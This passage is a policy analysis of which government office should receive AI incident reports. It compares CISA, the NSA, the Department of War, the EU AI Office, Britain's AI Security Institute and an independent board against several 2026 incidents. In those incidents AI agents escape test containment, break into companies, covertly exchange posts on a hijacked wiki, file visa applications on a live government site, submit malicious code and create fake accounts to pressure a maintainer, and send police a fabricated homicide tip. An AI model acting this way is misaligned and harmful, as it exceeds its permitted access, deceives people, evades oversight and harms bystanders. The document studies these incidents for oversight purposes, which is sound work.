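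The day after the force's first meeting, three agencies published the ten voluntary practices mentioned earlier. Each agency's mission gives it a reason to handle part of the subject. NIST's center tests models, the NSA spies on foreign communications and protects military systems, and CISA defends civilian networks. The NSA took part through its Super Intelligence Security Center.

The practices are meant for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Companies should limit what agents can reach and plan how to shut them down. They should preserve evidence if something goes wrong, and verify that containment works before restarting an agent. Only the last three practices concern reporting, whether to affected parties, the government or the public.

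In a control incident, an AI agent acts without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA count an attacker's commands as instructions, so if an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving machinery without permission.

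That distinction helps sort reports, but applying it takes investigation. On the first day, a developer may know only that its agent reached the internet, not whether someone outside told it to. The developer would need to report the event before it could classify it.

The practices also let each company set its own severity scores, and the three agencies list a common scale as future work. Until they write one, two companies could grade the same failure differently, making their reports hard to compare. NIST is working on related problems. In November it published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among future tasks.

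Three recipients are better than none, but someone has to decide which of them will warn possible victims. Otherwise each could work without knowing what the others are doing, as the SEC's two teams did with Madoff.

### CISA and its unfinished rule

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already does much of what a receiving office must do. It takes in reports of cyberattacks, looks for connections between them and warns other organizations. Federal civilian agencies must report to it, and others can do so voluntarily. On November 9, 2026, it introduced a more detailed reporting form to link events that look unrelated, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

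CISA's best qualification may be that it hears mostly from victims. A company whose AI agents have broken into several other companies may not realize it at first, as OpenAI did not. If the victims all report to CISA, an analyst there might see the common source before the developer does. The state laws depend entirely on the developer to recognize the connection.

However, CISA's form suits hacking better than other AI failures. People filing a report indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describe the attacker's behavior using ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' methods. The case of the model that filed visa applications on the State Department's real website fits none of these categories. CISA could easily add a category for control incidents, but the staff who read the reports would still be experts on intruders.

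A larger worry is how long CISA has taken to make reporting compulsory. Congress told it to in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The timetable since then has slipped repeatedly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Congress passes the law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for a final rule |
| September 2026 | CISA misses its own later target |
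| October 1, 2026 | The rule goes to the White House for review |
| November 10, 2026 | The review is still pending |

Once CISA's rule takes effect, companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the rule's delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Many companies had also asked CISA to narrow the rule and align it with other agencies' requirements. Those requests would have slowed any host agency, so the delay is only modest evidence against choosing CISA and better evidence against making a reporting duty wait for a regulation.

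Staffing is a more direct problem for CISA. The agency had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both CISA and FEMA, reassigned some CISA staff to immigration and border agencies. Congress limited such transfers out of FEMA after Hurricane Katrina, but those limits don't cover CISA.

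CISA's standing in the administration also looks weak. It helped write the October practices but was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). An AI incident unit inside CISA would suit the agency's mission but could still lose staff to work that its parent department favors.

### The intelligence agencies and secrecy

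The intelligence agencies can store dangerous technical details securely, and they know what foreign governments are trying to steal. Commerce and CISA can't easily match either advantage. If a developer reported that someone had copied its model's weights, the NSA might recognize the thief's methods from classified sources.

The security agencies have a mission that can conflict with warning people. The NSA looks for software flaws it can use for spying, and it also advises Americans on how to stay secure. Telling a manufacturer about a flaw protects the public but ends the flaw's value for spying. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which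 disrupted hospitals across England because many computers still lacked the fix.

The NSA usually discloses what it finds. In 2015 it said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. In 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. The government also has a formal process in which several agencies weigh disclosure against secrecy. So the conflict does not always end badly for the public, but outsiders can't check individual decisions.

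An AI incident report could raise the same conflict. If AI agents discovered a new way into a widely used system, the details would help the system's owner fix the flaw and might help the NSA exploit it. The NSA would then have a reason to delay the warning it was meant to send under the law.

Even without such a conflict, secrecy would limit learning. An engineer at another developer could not read a classified analysis without a security clearance, nor could most of the outside researchers who might notice a mistake in it. METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face break-in was useful partly because any company could compare it with its own tests. NASA's aviation reports are useful for the same reason.

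The intelligence agencies can publish when they choose to, as the NSA did with the October practices, which are marked as shareable by anyone. But they would make better advisers than hosts of the reporting system. A civilian office could receive the reports, ask the NSA about suspected foreign theft, and decide for itself when to warn the public.

### The Department of War as customer and recipient

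Michael is arranging to receive reports of failures in technology that his own department buys. In the summer of 2025, the department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It therefore has a strong practical reason to want prompt reports, because a model that evades its developer's controls might do the same on a military network.

The Defense Department also has experience obtaining reports through contracts. For about a decade, many defense contractors have had to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects sensitive defense information. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine them on request. The department could write similar terms for control incidents into its AI contracts without waiting for Congress. Those terms would bind only its suppliers, but its suppliers include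 several of the largest AI developers.

A developer that sells AI to the Department of War may hesitate to report its failures to the department, because a report could lose it the next contract and a competitor that reported less would look safer. The department might also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that its own forces were using. It would depend on a few developers for tools, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on its largest bank for fees, and those developers would depend on it for revenue.

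The department has already had poor relations with one developer. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Michael took a leading part in that dispute. Anthropic still told the government about the visa applications later that year, so a bad relationship does not always stop a company from reporting. But that case involved little harm, and the State Department might have discovered the applications anyway, so it is weaker evidence of whether a developer would volunteer something that only its own engineers knew.

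A military host would also tend to notice stolen weights and cyberattacks, which are familiar military problems, more than other incidents. It might regard a model that deceived its developer during a commercial test as the company's own concern, though California's legislators thought such deception serious enough to report even if no one was hurt.

### The Energy Department and the Federal Trade Commission

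The Energy Department has the strongest scientific staff of any candidate. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers, and their weapons scientists can judge whether a model's output reveals dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The department already collects reports of accidents and near misses from the contractors that run its sites. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the department test advanced AI systems.

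The Department of Energy inherited reactor development from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was split in 1975. It now has a similar role in AI through its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and works with leading developers to speed up science with AI. An incident at one of those developers could set back the department's own project. Its laboratories could still help analyze reports that another agency receives first.

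The Federal Trade Commission doesn't promote AI, can compel companies to hand over records, and already requires some financial firms to report data breaches to it. But it is an enforcer mainly concerned with whether companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a model that deceives its own developer may not harm any consumers.

The commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. Stan reported the investigation in October, and the commission confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed both companies. Its chair, Ferguson, helps lead the task force that wants developers to report such escapes immediately. A company's lawyers will assume that anything they tell the task force could reach the commission's investigators, as pilots assumed when the FAA asked them to report their mistakes in 1975. The White House could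 reduce that fear by promising in writing to keep the reports from Ferguson's staff, though the task force has no legal power to bind the commission to that promise.

The investigation also covers METR, which helped reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. If outside researchers expect a subpoena after they examine an incident, fewer of them will agree to do it, and the government has few people who could replace them.

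## Purpose-built homes: the European AI Office, testing institutes and an independent investigation board

An office created for AI has no other duties to distract it, but it usually belongs to a larger department with its own mission. The European AI Office sits in the part of the European Commission that promotes Europe's digital industry, and Britain's AI Security Institute sits in a ministry with a similar aim. An independent board would avoid this problem. The United States has one for chemical accidents, but President Trump has repeatedly proposed closing it.

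### The European AI Office

In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, according to Holistic AI's *European Artificial Intelligence Office Established*. The Commission instead created it in January 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its department for communications networks, content and technology. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* puts the Office under that department's annual management plan. AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office* says that, besides enforcing the EU's AI Act, the Office must help the Commission reap AI's social and economic benefits.

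Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, also leads the EU's plan to bring AI into its main industries. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she said the plan's goal is "to spark innovation and make our businesses more competitive". In November 2026 the Office was inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs, according to the European Commission.

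The Minerals Management Service had a similar mix of duties, but it policed the companies whose production it wanted. The AI Office mostly polices American companies while promoting European ones, so a warning that embarrassed OpenAI would do European developers little harm. The conflict would be sharper if the incident happened at Mistral, the leading French developer, or if the Office had to withdraw an American model that many European businesses used. Because it promotes European AI, the Office may also find it easier to be strict with foreign competitors, and an American company could use suspicion of this bias to discredit a sound finding.

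The Office has far more technical staff than any US state has assigned to the job. Before its enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. That unit has to cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. Five members of Parliament warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts, who held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents.

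Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to compel companies to hand over documents, let it evaluate their models and take corrective measures. Before then it had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation.

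An incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine too, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* California's emergency office had no such power. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, under rules that Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces.

### Article 55 and its deadlines

By July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible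 corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The act defines a serious incident by its consequences. It must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines:

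| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a hacked server. The difference makes sense because a breach can spread while the company waits, and it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

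The deadlines run from the day the company learns its model was involved. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. The deadline would have been July 23 under Illinois's rule and August 4 under California's.

The code asks for much more information than California does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of that. It must also look for incidents in news reports and research, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. That should help catch incidents the developer would otherwise miss, although it still relies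 on the developer to search.

According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office both reads the reports and pursues fines, so a developer's lawyers have the same reason to be cautious that pilots had when the FAA collected their reports.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters takes the exemption to cover testing before release and notes that Article 55's reporting duty relates to market access.

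Herbosch, a member of the Commission's expert panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. One argument that it was reportable is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out is a released product available in Europe. Another is that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, though MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to stay contained.

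GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is the stronger argument, because it doesn't require treating an escape as a kind of test. But it makes the duty depend on which models happened to take part. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a good case for staying silent. A company's unreleased models are often its most capable, and California's law, despite its gaps, does cover internal models.

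OpenAI seems to read its European duty to report incidents narrowly. In September, outside researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission said it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

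Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German website to the Commission. OpenAI's agents had used the site, a dormant wiki, to exchange about 18,000 posts over two months, until outside researchers noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that the Commission had confirmed receiving OpenAI's notice. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which report the spokesperson meant. Either way, the incident shows a gap in the code, since no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

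### What the Commission did next

On August 24 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office opened a channel for whistleblowers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By October 9, the Commission had formally demanded answers from both companies, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies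 had changed since.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The research exemption could decide these cases too, although people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

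Eighty days passed between OpenAI's public disclosure and October 9, which is far too slow for a warning, even allowing for the Office's lack of enforcement powers until August. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But the Office had staff who could tell that the companies' first answers were inadequate, and the power to insist on better ones. Those two advantages probably matter more than the Office being new. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had both when it challenged Cruise's incomplete video, although it was not designed for driverless cars.

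### Britain's institute and its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute has technical skill but no regulatory power. Since 2023 it has built a technical staff of more than 100, and it tests leading developers' models, often before release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot fine them or stop a release.

In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Few government offices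 could have run that experiment, and none of the three US state offices could.

But the institute had run the original test with live internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards off. Investigators had to ask whether that was reasonable, and the institute had an interest in finding that it was. Anthropic, which published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", had the opposite interest, since weak containment would make its model look less culpable. Neither organization was a neutral judge of its own part, though both were open about what happened and nothing suggests that either distorted its findings.

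The US state laws would not have filled this gap. They require developers, but not outside testers, to report incidents, and California's category for deception applies only when a model deceives its developer, whereas this model deceived a stranger. A simple remedy would be to require any government tester to report its own incidents to another office within the same deadlines as a company. The Commerce Department's AI center would need the same rule if it both tested models and received incident reports.

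### The case for an independent board

A separate investigator would have no tests, approvals or industry of its own to defend. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes such an investigator. Under this proposal, the law would require companies to report certain incidents, and companies and the public could report others voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases and recommend changes.

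They base their argument on other industries. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In transportation, boards looked for root causes, and regulators could base safety measures on the boards' findings. Dixon and Frase also wanted one federal set of definitions, because separate state and industry rules would produce inconsistent data. The California, New York and Illinois laws are still similar enough to avoid most of that problem, but the EU's definition is already quite different from theirs.

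*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the research organization GovAI published on September 18, 2026, starts with the Hugging Face case. METR and Redwood's voluntary investigation of that case produced useful lessons, but its limited scope left important questions open. GovAI also notes that the EU's rules do not require outside investigations or make developers share what they learn with one another. It recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Either a standing board or investigators whom a regulator appoints for each case could do this work.

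Such investigators would need more than a company's written account. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. For an incident like the Hugging Face one, that would have to include the agents' logs and messages, the monitoring system's alerts, and a copy of each model as it was that day, so that investigators could rerun it. GovAI also asks for better ways to tell whose agent carried out an action, which took days in the Hugging Face case.

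They would also need the power to subpoena documents and testimony from the developer, cloud providers and victims. A company can delay a subpoena by fighting it in court, and the logs might be gone by the time a judge rules, so the duty to preserve evidence should apply automatically.

The staff could be small. If a serious case takes four investigators three months, 20 investigators could complete 20 cases a year. At $300,000 per investigator, the figure used earlier for a state team, they would cost $6 million, plus the computing needed to rerun models.

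### What happened to the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board comes closest to this design for a single industry. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the NTSB. The chemical board can subpoena evidence and recommend changes, but it cannot fine companies or write safety standards.

The board took a long time to become useful. It did not open until 1998. The 1990 law also required it to make companies report accidental chemical releases, but it issued a rule to do so only in 2020, after a court ordered it to. It was also slow to get evidence when it investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout, because Transocean, the rig's owner, resisted its subpoenas until an appeals court ruled for the board in 2014. The final volumes of its report came out in 2016, six years after the disaster.

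The board's independence has not protected it from neglect or from White House attempts to close it. From May 2020 until early 2022, only one of its five seats was filled. Trump's first-term budgets proposed eliminating the board, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the administration again proposed closing it, this time by the end of September 2026, arguing that its work duplicated that of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies. Congress again provided money for fiscal 2026. The board costs only about $14 million a year, so closing it would save almost nothing, but few voters would notice if it disappeared, whereas FEMA had governors and disaster victims to defend it.

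An AI board would have equally few natural defenders, and the industry it investigated would be much richer. A law could fund the board for several years at once, but a later Congress could repeal that law. A duty inside a large department is harder to abolish, but the department can quietly deprive it of resources, as happened at FEMA.

### Too little work, or too close to one industry

Whether a board would have enough work depends mostly on what it could investigate. A board limited to the US states' critical safety incidents might have had nothing to investigate through November 2026. If it could also investigate near misses, it would have had at least eight cases from 2026 that are already public, including the Hugging Face break-in, the German wiki, RubyGems, the institute's test and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. METR's collection of 44 incidents suggests there are many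 more.

The risk of capture is harder to dismiss. The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an industry can capture an agency more easily when the agency deals only with that industry. An AI board that could not approve models or write rules would have fewer favors to give, but it could still help a developer greatly by blaming an accident on an outside tester or a careless customer.

Adding an AI division to the NTSB would reduce that risk, because AI companies would be only one of several industries it investigates. It would also save years, since the NTSB already has subpoena power, procedures for interviewing witnesses and a reputation to protect. But AI incidents would compete with plane crashes for the board's attention, and a crash that killed 200 people would take priority. The AI division would need its own budget, and the board would need at least one member who understood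 AI.

A government that needs investigators sooner could appoint a temporary commission after a serious incident, as President Carter did after Three Mile Island. That commission reported within about seven months. But a temporary commission disbands once it finishes, leaving nobody to notice if a later incident is similar.

### A whole department, or an international body

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a Reason magazine article that November, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law.

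A cabinet department could hire more people than a small board, and its secretary could take a warning directly to the president. But it would be a poor place to send candid incident reports if it also enforced the ban, because a developer reporting that its model had evaded control might be admitting to having built an illegal system. The department would need to keep its investigators separate from its enforcers, a separation the FRONTIER Act lacks.

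No national office can investigate an incident in every country it affects. Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk reports that a group of civil society organizations has asked EU leaders to support it. Singapore has proposed an international pilot. Any such body would depend on national offices for evidence, because it could not compel an American company to hand over logs unless US law allowed it. An easier first step would be to agree on a common report form, so that investigators in Brussels and Sacramento could tell when they were looking at the same failure.

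## The candidates compared on the same incidents

The past cases suggest five questions to ask about any host for AI incident reports:

1. Does the host gain when AI developers succeed? The Minerals Management Service policed companies whose oil production it wanted.
2. Would incident work compete with the host's main work or support it? FEMA's disaster work lost money and staff inside a department built to fight terrorism.
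3. Can its staff read the reports? The SEC had detailed warnings about Madoff for years and missed the fraud.
4. Will developers and their employees tell it the truth? Pilots reported their mistakes to NASA after mostly ignoring a similar FAA program.
5. Can it act on a report and share what it learns? The Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked into the Davis-Besse event but did not warn the operators of similar plants.

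In the table, E marks an answer based on evidence, meaning the host's own record or the law that governs the host. I marks an inference, usually from another industry.

| Host | Gains from developers' success? | Competes with main work? | Can read reports? | Will hear the truth? | Can act and share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office (California, Illinois) | No (E) | Fits intake and warnings, competes for attention (I) | Hacking yes, model deception doubtful (I) | Probably only what the law demands (I) | Can share reports, can't demand a model's logs (E) |
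| Financial regulator (New York) | No, though developers pay its costs (E) | Competes, but fees protect its budget (I) | Good at checking companies' accounts, short of engineers (I) | Somewhat, since another office sues (I) | Can add reporting rules, can't demand logs (E) |
| Commerce office | Yes, though less so inside NIST (E) | Fits model testing, competes with export promotion (I) | Yes (E) | Companies share models, perhaps not failures (I) | Only advises now; House bills would add powers (E) |
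| Cyber or defense agency | CISA no; Department of War yes, as a customer (E) | Fits break-ins and theft, little else (I) | Hacking yes, other model behavior partly (I) | Victims may; suppliers may hold back (I) | CISA can warn widely; secrecy limits the NSA (E) |
| European AI Office | Partly, through European developers (E) | Little, since all its work concerns AI (I) | Yes (E) | OpenAI reported one breach, but its first answers fell short (E) | Can compel answers and fine, slowly so far (E) |
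| Independent board | No (I) | No other work, perhaps too little of its own (I) | If it can hire (I) | More than an enforcer would (I) | Can investigate and publish, can't order changes (I) |

Seventeen of the 30 answers are inferences, including all those about competing work and all but one about candor. The board's answers are all inferences because no such board exists for AI, which partly explains why it looks good. The Chemical Safety Board also looked good as a plan, but it took eight years to open.

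Companies' willingness to be candid with federal agencies could change soon. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's site, the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would help if the Federal Trade Commission agreed to do so, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

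An office that can only ask questions may not get answers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office repeats a question from August 10 that it says the company's reply did not address. The office had asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic in Anthropic's test environments before July 23, and who was responsible for checking the logs. California's and New York's offices can't demand records either, so they would be in the same position.

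### Which incidents the law covers

How a host handles reports matters only for the incidents reported to it, so the table below gives the most likely reading of each set of rules for four incidents: the Hugging Face breach, two Anthropic incidents from the same summer, and a hypothetical theft of a model's weights by a foreign state.

| Incident | The three state laws | EU rules | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
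|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California | Disputed | Probably | Probably | Control incident |
| Visa applications on a live site | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Control incident |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes, if the model is on the European market | Yes | Yes | Cybersecurity incident |

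The state laws probably cover none of the four incidents, so moving California's reports to a better agency would not have brought that agency a report of any of them. The problem is the definition, which only legislators can fully fix, although New York's office might be able to fix part of it by rule.

The Philadelphia tip is a hard case even under the broad federal definition. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies". Hardly any operator wants its model to invent evidence about a murder, so it seems fair to infer an implicit policy against it. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is from Anthropic's line of small models and may fall below the computing threshold in the state laws.

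When the law doesn't require disclosure, it depends on the company. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed both of its incidents. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

The comparisons that follow assume that the law covered each incident and that the developer obeyed it.

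### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told the public about the breach on July 21, two days before a 72-hour deadline would have expired. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the report would have been due on July 27. Every office could therefore have learned about the breach from the news and still received the report on time.

Only a host that takes reports from victims could have acted sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, so CISA could have warned other companies about the method five days before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from outside researchers, AI companies, their victims and government testers. An office that relies on developers' reports would not hear from most of these sources.

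After July 21, the useful work was checking OpenAI's account. The European AI Office could compel documents, but only from August 2. Commerce's AI center could probably have read the agents' logs if OpenAI had shared them. An emergency office could have passed on a warning but done little else.

How much this counts against the emergency office depends on what went wrong. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If that is right, California's cybersecurity center could understand most such reports without machine learning specialists. But a faulty test environment does not explain why the model in the British institute's test attacked even after staff told it that the target was a real person. The next model may also find a gap that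 the standards don't cover.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's model filed one visa application with the State Department in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered its incidents with government systems in late September and told the department on October 8, more than four months after the first application, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

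Any of the hosts could have made the urgent phone call to the State Department. New York's regulator would probably also have asked why Anthropic's controls let a test model reach a live government site. Commerce's center could also have tested whether other companies' models do the same thing when a practice form fails to load. The European AI Office could have run that test too, but it would have had little reason to investigate an incident confined to an American website.

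No host needed to order a remedy, because Anthropic itself switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). A receiving office would have been more useful to everyone else. It could have told other developers to check their own practice websites and kept the details that Anthropic left out of its public account. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

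### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a web page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam and never sent it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

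The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 days. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the news six days earlier, on October 1, and a seven-day deadline two days earlier. California's deadline would have fallen on October 13, after the police had found out. So a different host with a stricter deadline could have saved about a week at most.

To find the tip sooner, someone would have had to check the model's actions in July. A host could push for such checks if it had the power to set monitoring rules, or if it read developers' regular filings and asked how often they reviewed their logs. The victim could not have helped, because nothing on the form showed the police that an AI had written it. The federal practices call for companies to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but an outsider has to know which company to contact.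 If AI agents had to identify themselves, a clerk could have reported this one the next morning.

In practice, the White House task force acted as the receiving office. Its leaders demanded full public transparency and called notification "not optional", but named no penalty. The demand probably changed little, because Anthropic had already told the Philadelphia police that it planned to publish, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

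### A foreign state steals a model's weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased American model on March 1, the developer notices on March 21, and nobody is hurt. The three states would receive no report. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would receive one by March 28. The European code's five-day deadline would fall on March 26, but the developer could argue that the EU's research exemption applies because the model is unreleased. The developer would also hesitate to send the details to a foreign government.

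Nobody can recall a file once it has been copied, but the government can still warn other developers about the method, work out who stole it, and prepare for someone running the model without its safeguards. The NSA is better placed to do most of this than any civilian host, and it might learn of the theft before the developer does. If it saw the stolen files while spying on the thief, it would be the one to tell the developer, so a reporting deadline would have made no difference.

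The NSA would also have the strongest reason to delay warning other developers, since a warning could reveal to the thief that someone was watching. A civilian office that had received its own report from the developer could press for an earlier warning. Commerce can also restrict exports to companies that help the thief. An emergency office would probably pass the report to the FBI, and an independent board would finish its investigation long after the weights were in use.

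### How the ranking changes with the goal

| If this matters most | Strongest host | Next | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | CISA | Emergency office | Independent board |
| Learning | Independent board | Commerce's center, inside NIST | Emergency office |
| Enforcement | European AI Office | Commerce, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Independent board |

CISA leads on speed because it already takes reports from victims and sends out warnings, though it has lost about a third of its staff. The board would learn the most only if it received reports of near misses and could demand logs. Otherwise, Commerce's center would probably learn more, since it tests models before release.

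The ranking on enforcement has the best evidence behind it, because the European AI Office's powers are already in force. In the United States, an enforcer might have few laws it could apply. Fischer and Presta point out that federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and when an agent acts on its own, it isn't clear that anyone did. A new statute could also set its threshold too high. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. None of the three real incidents came close to that level of harm.

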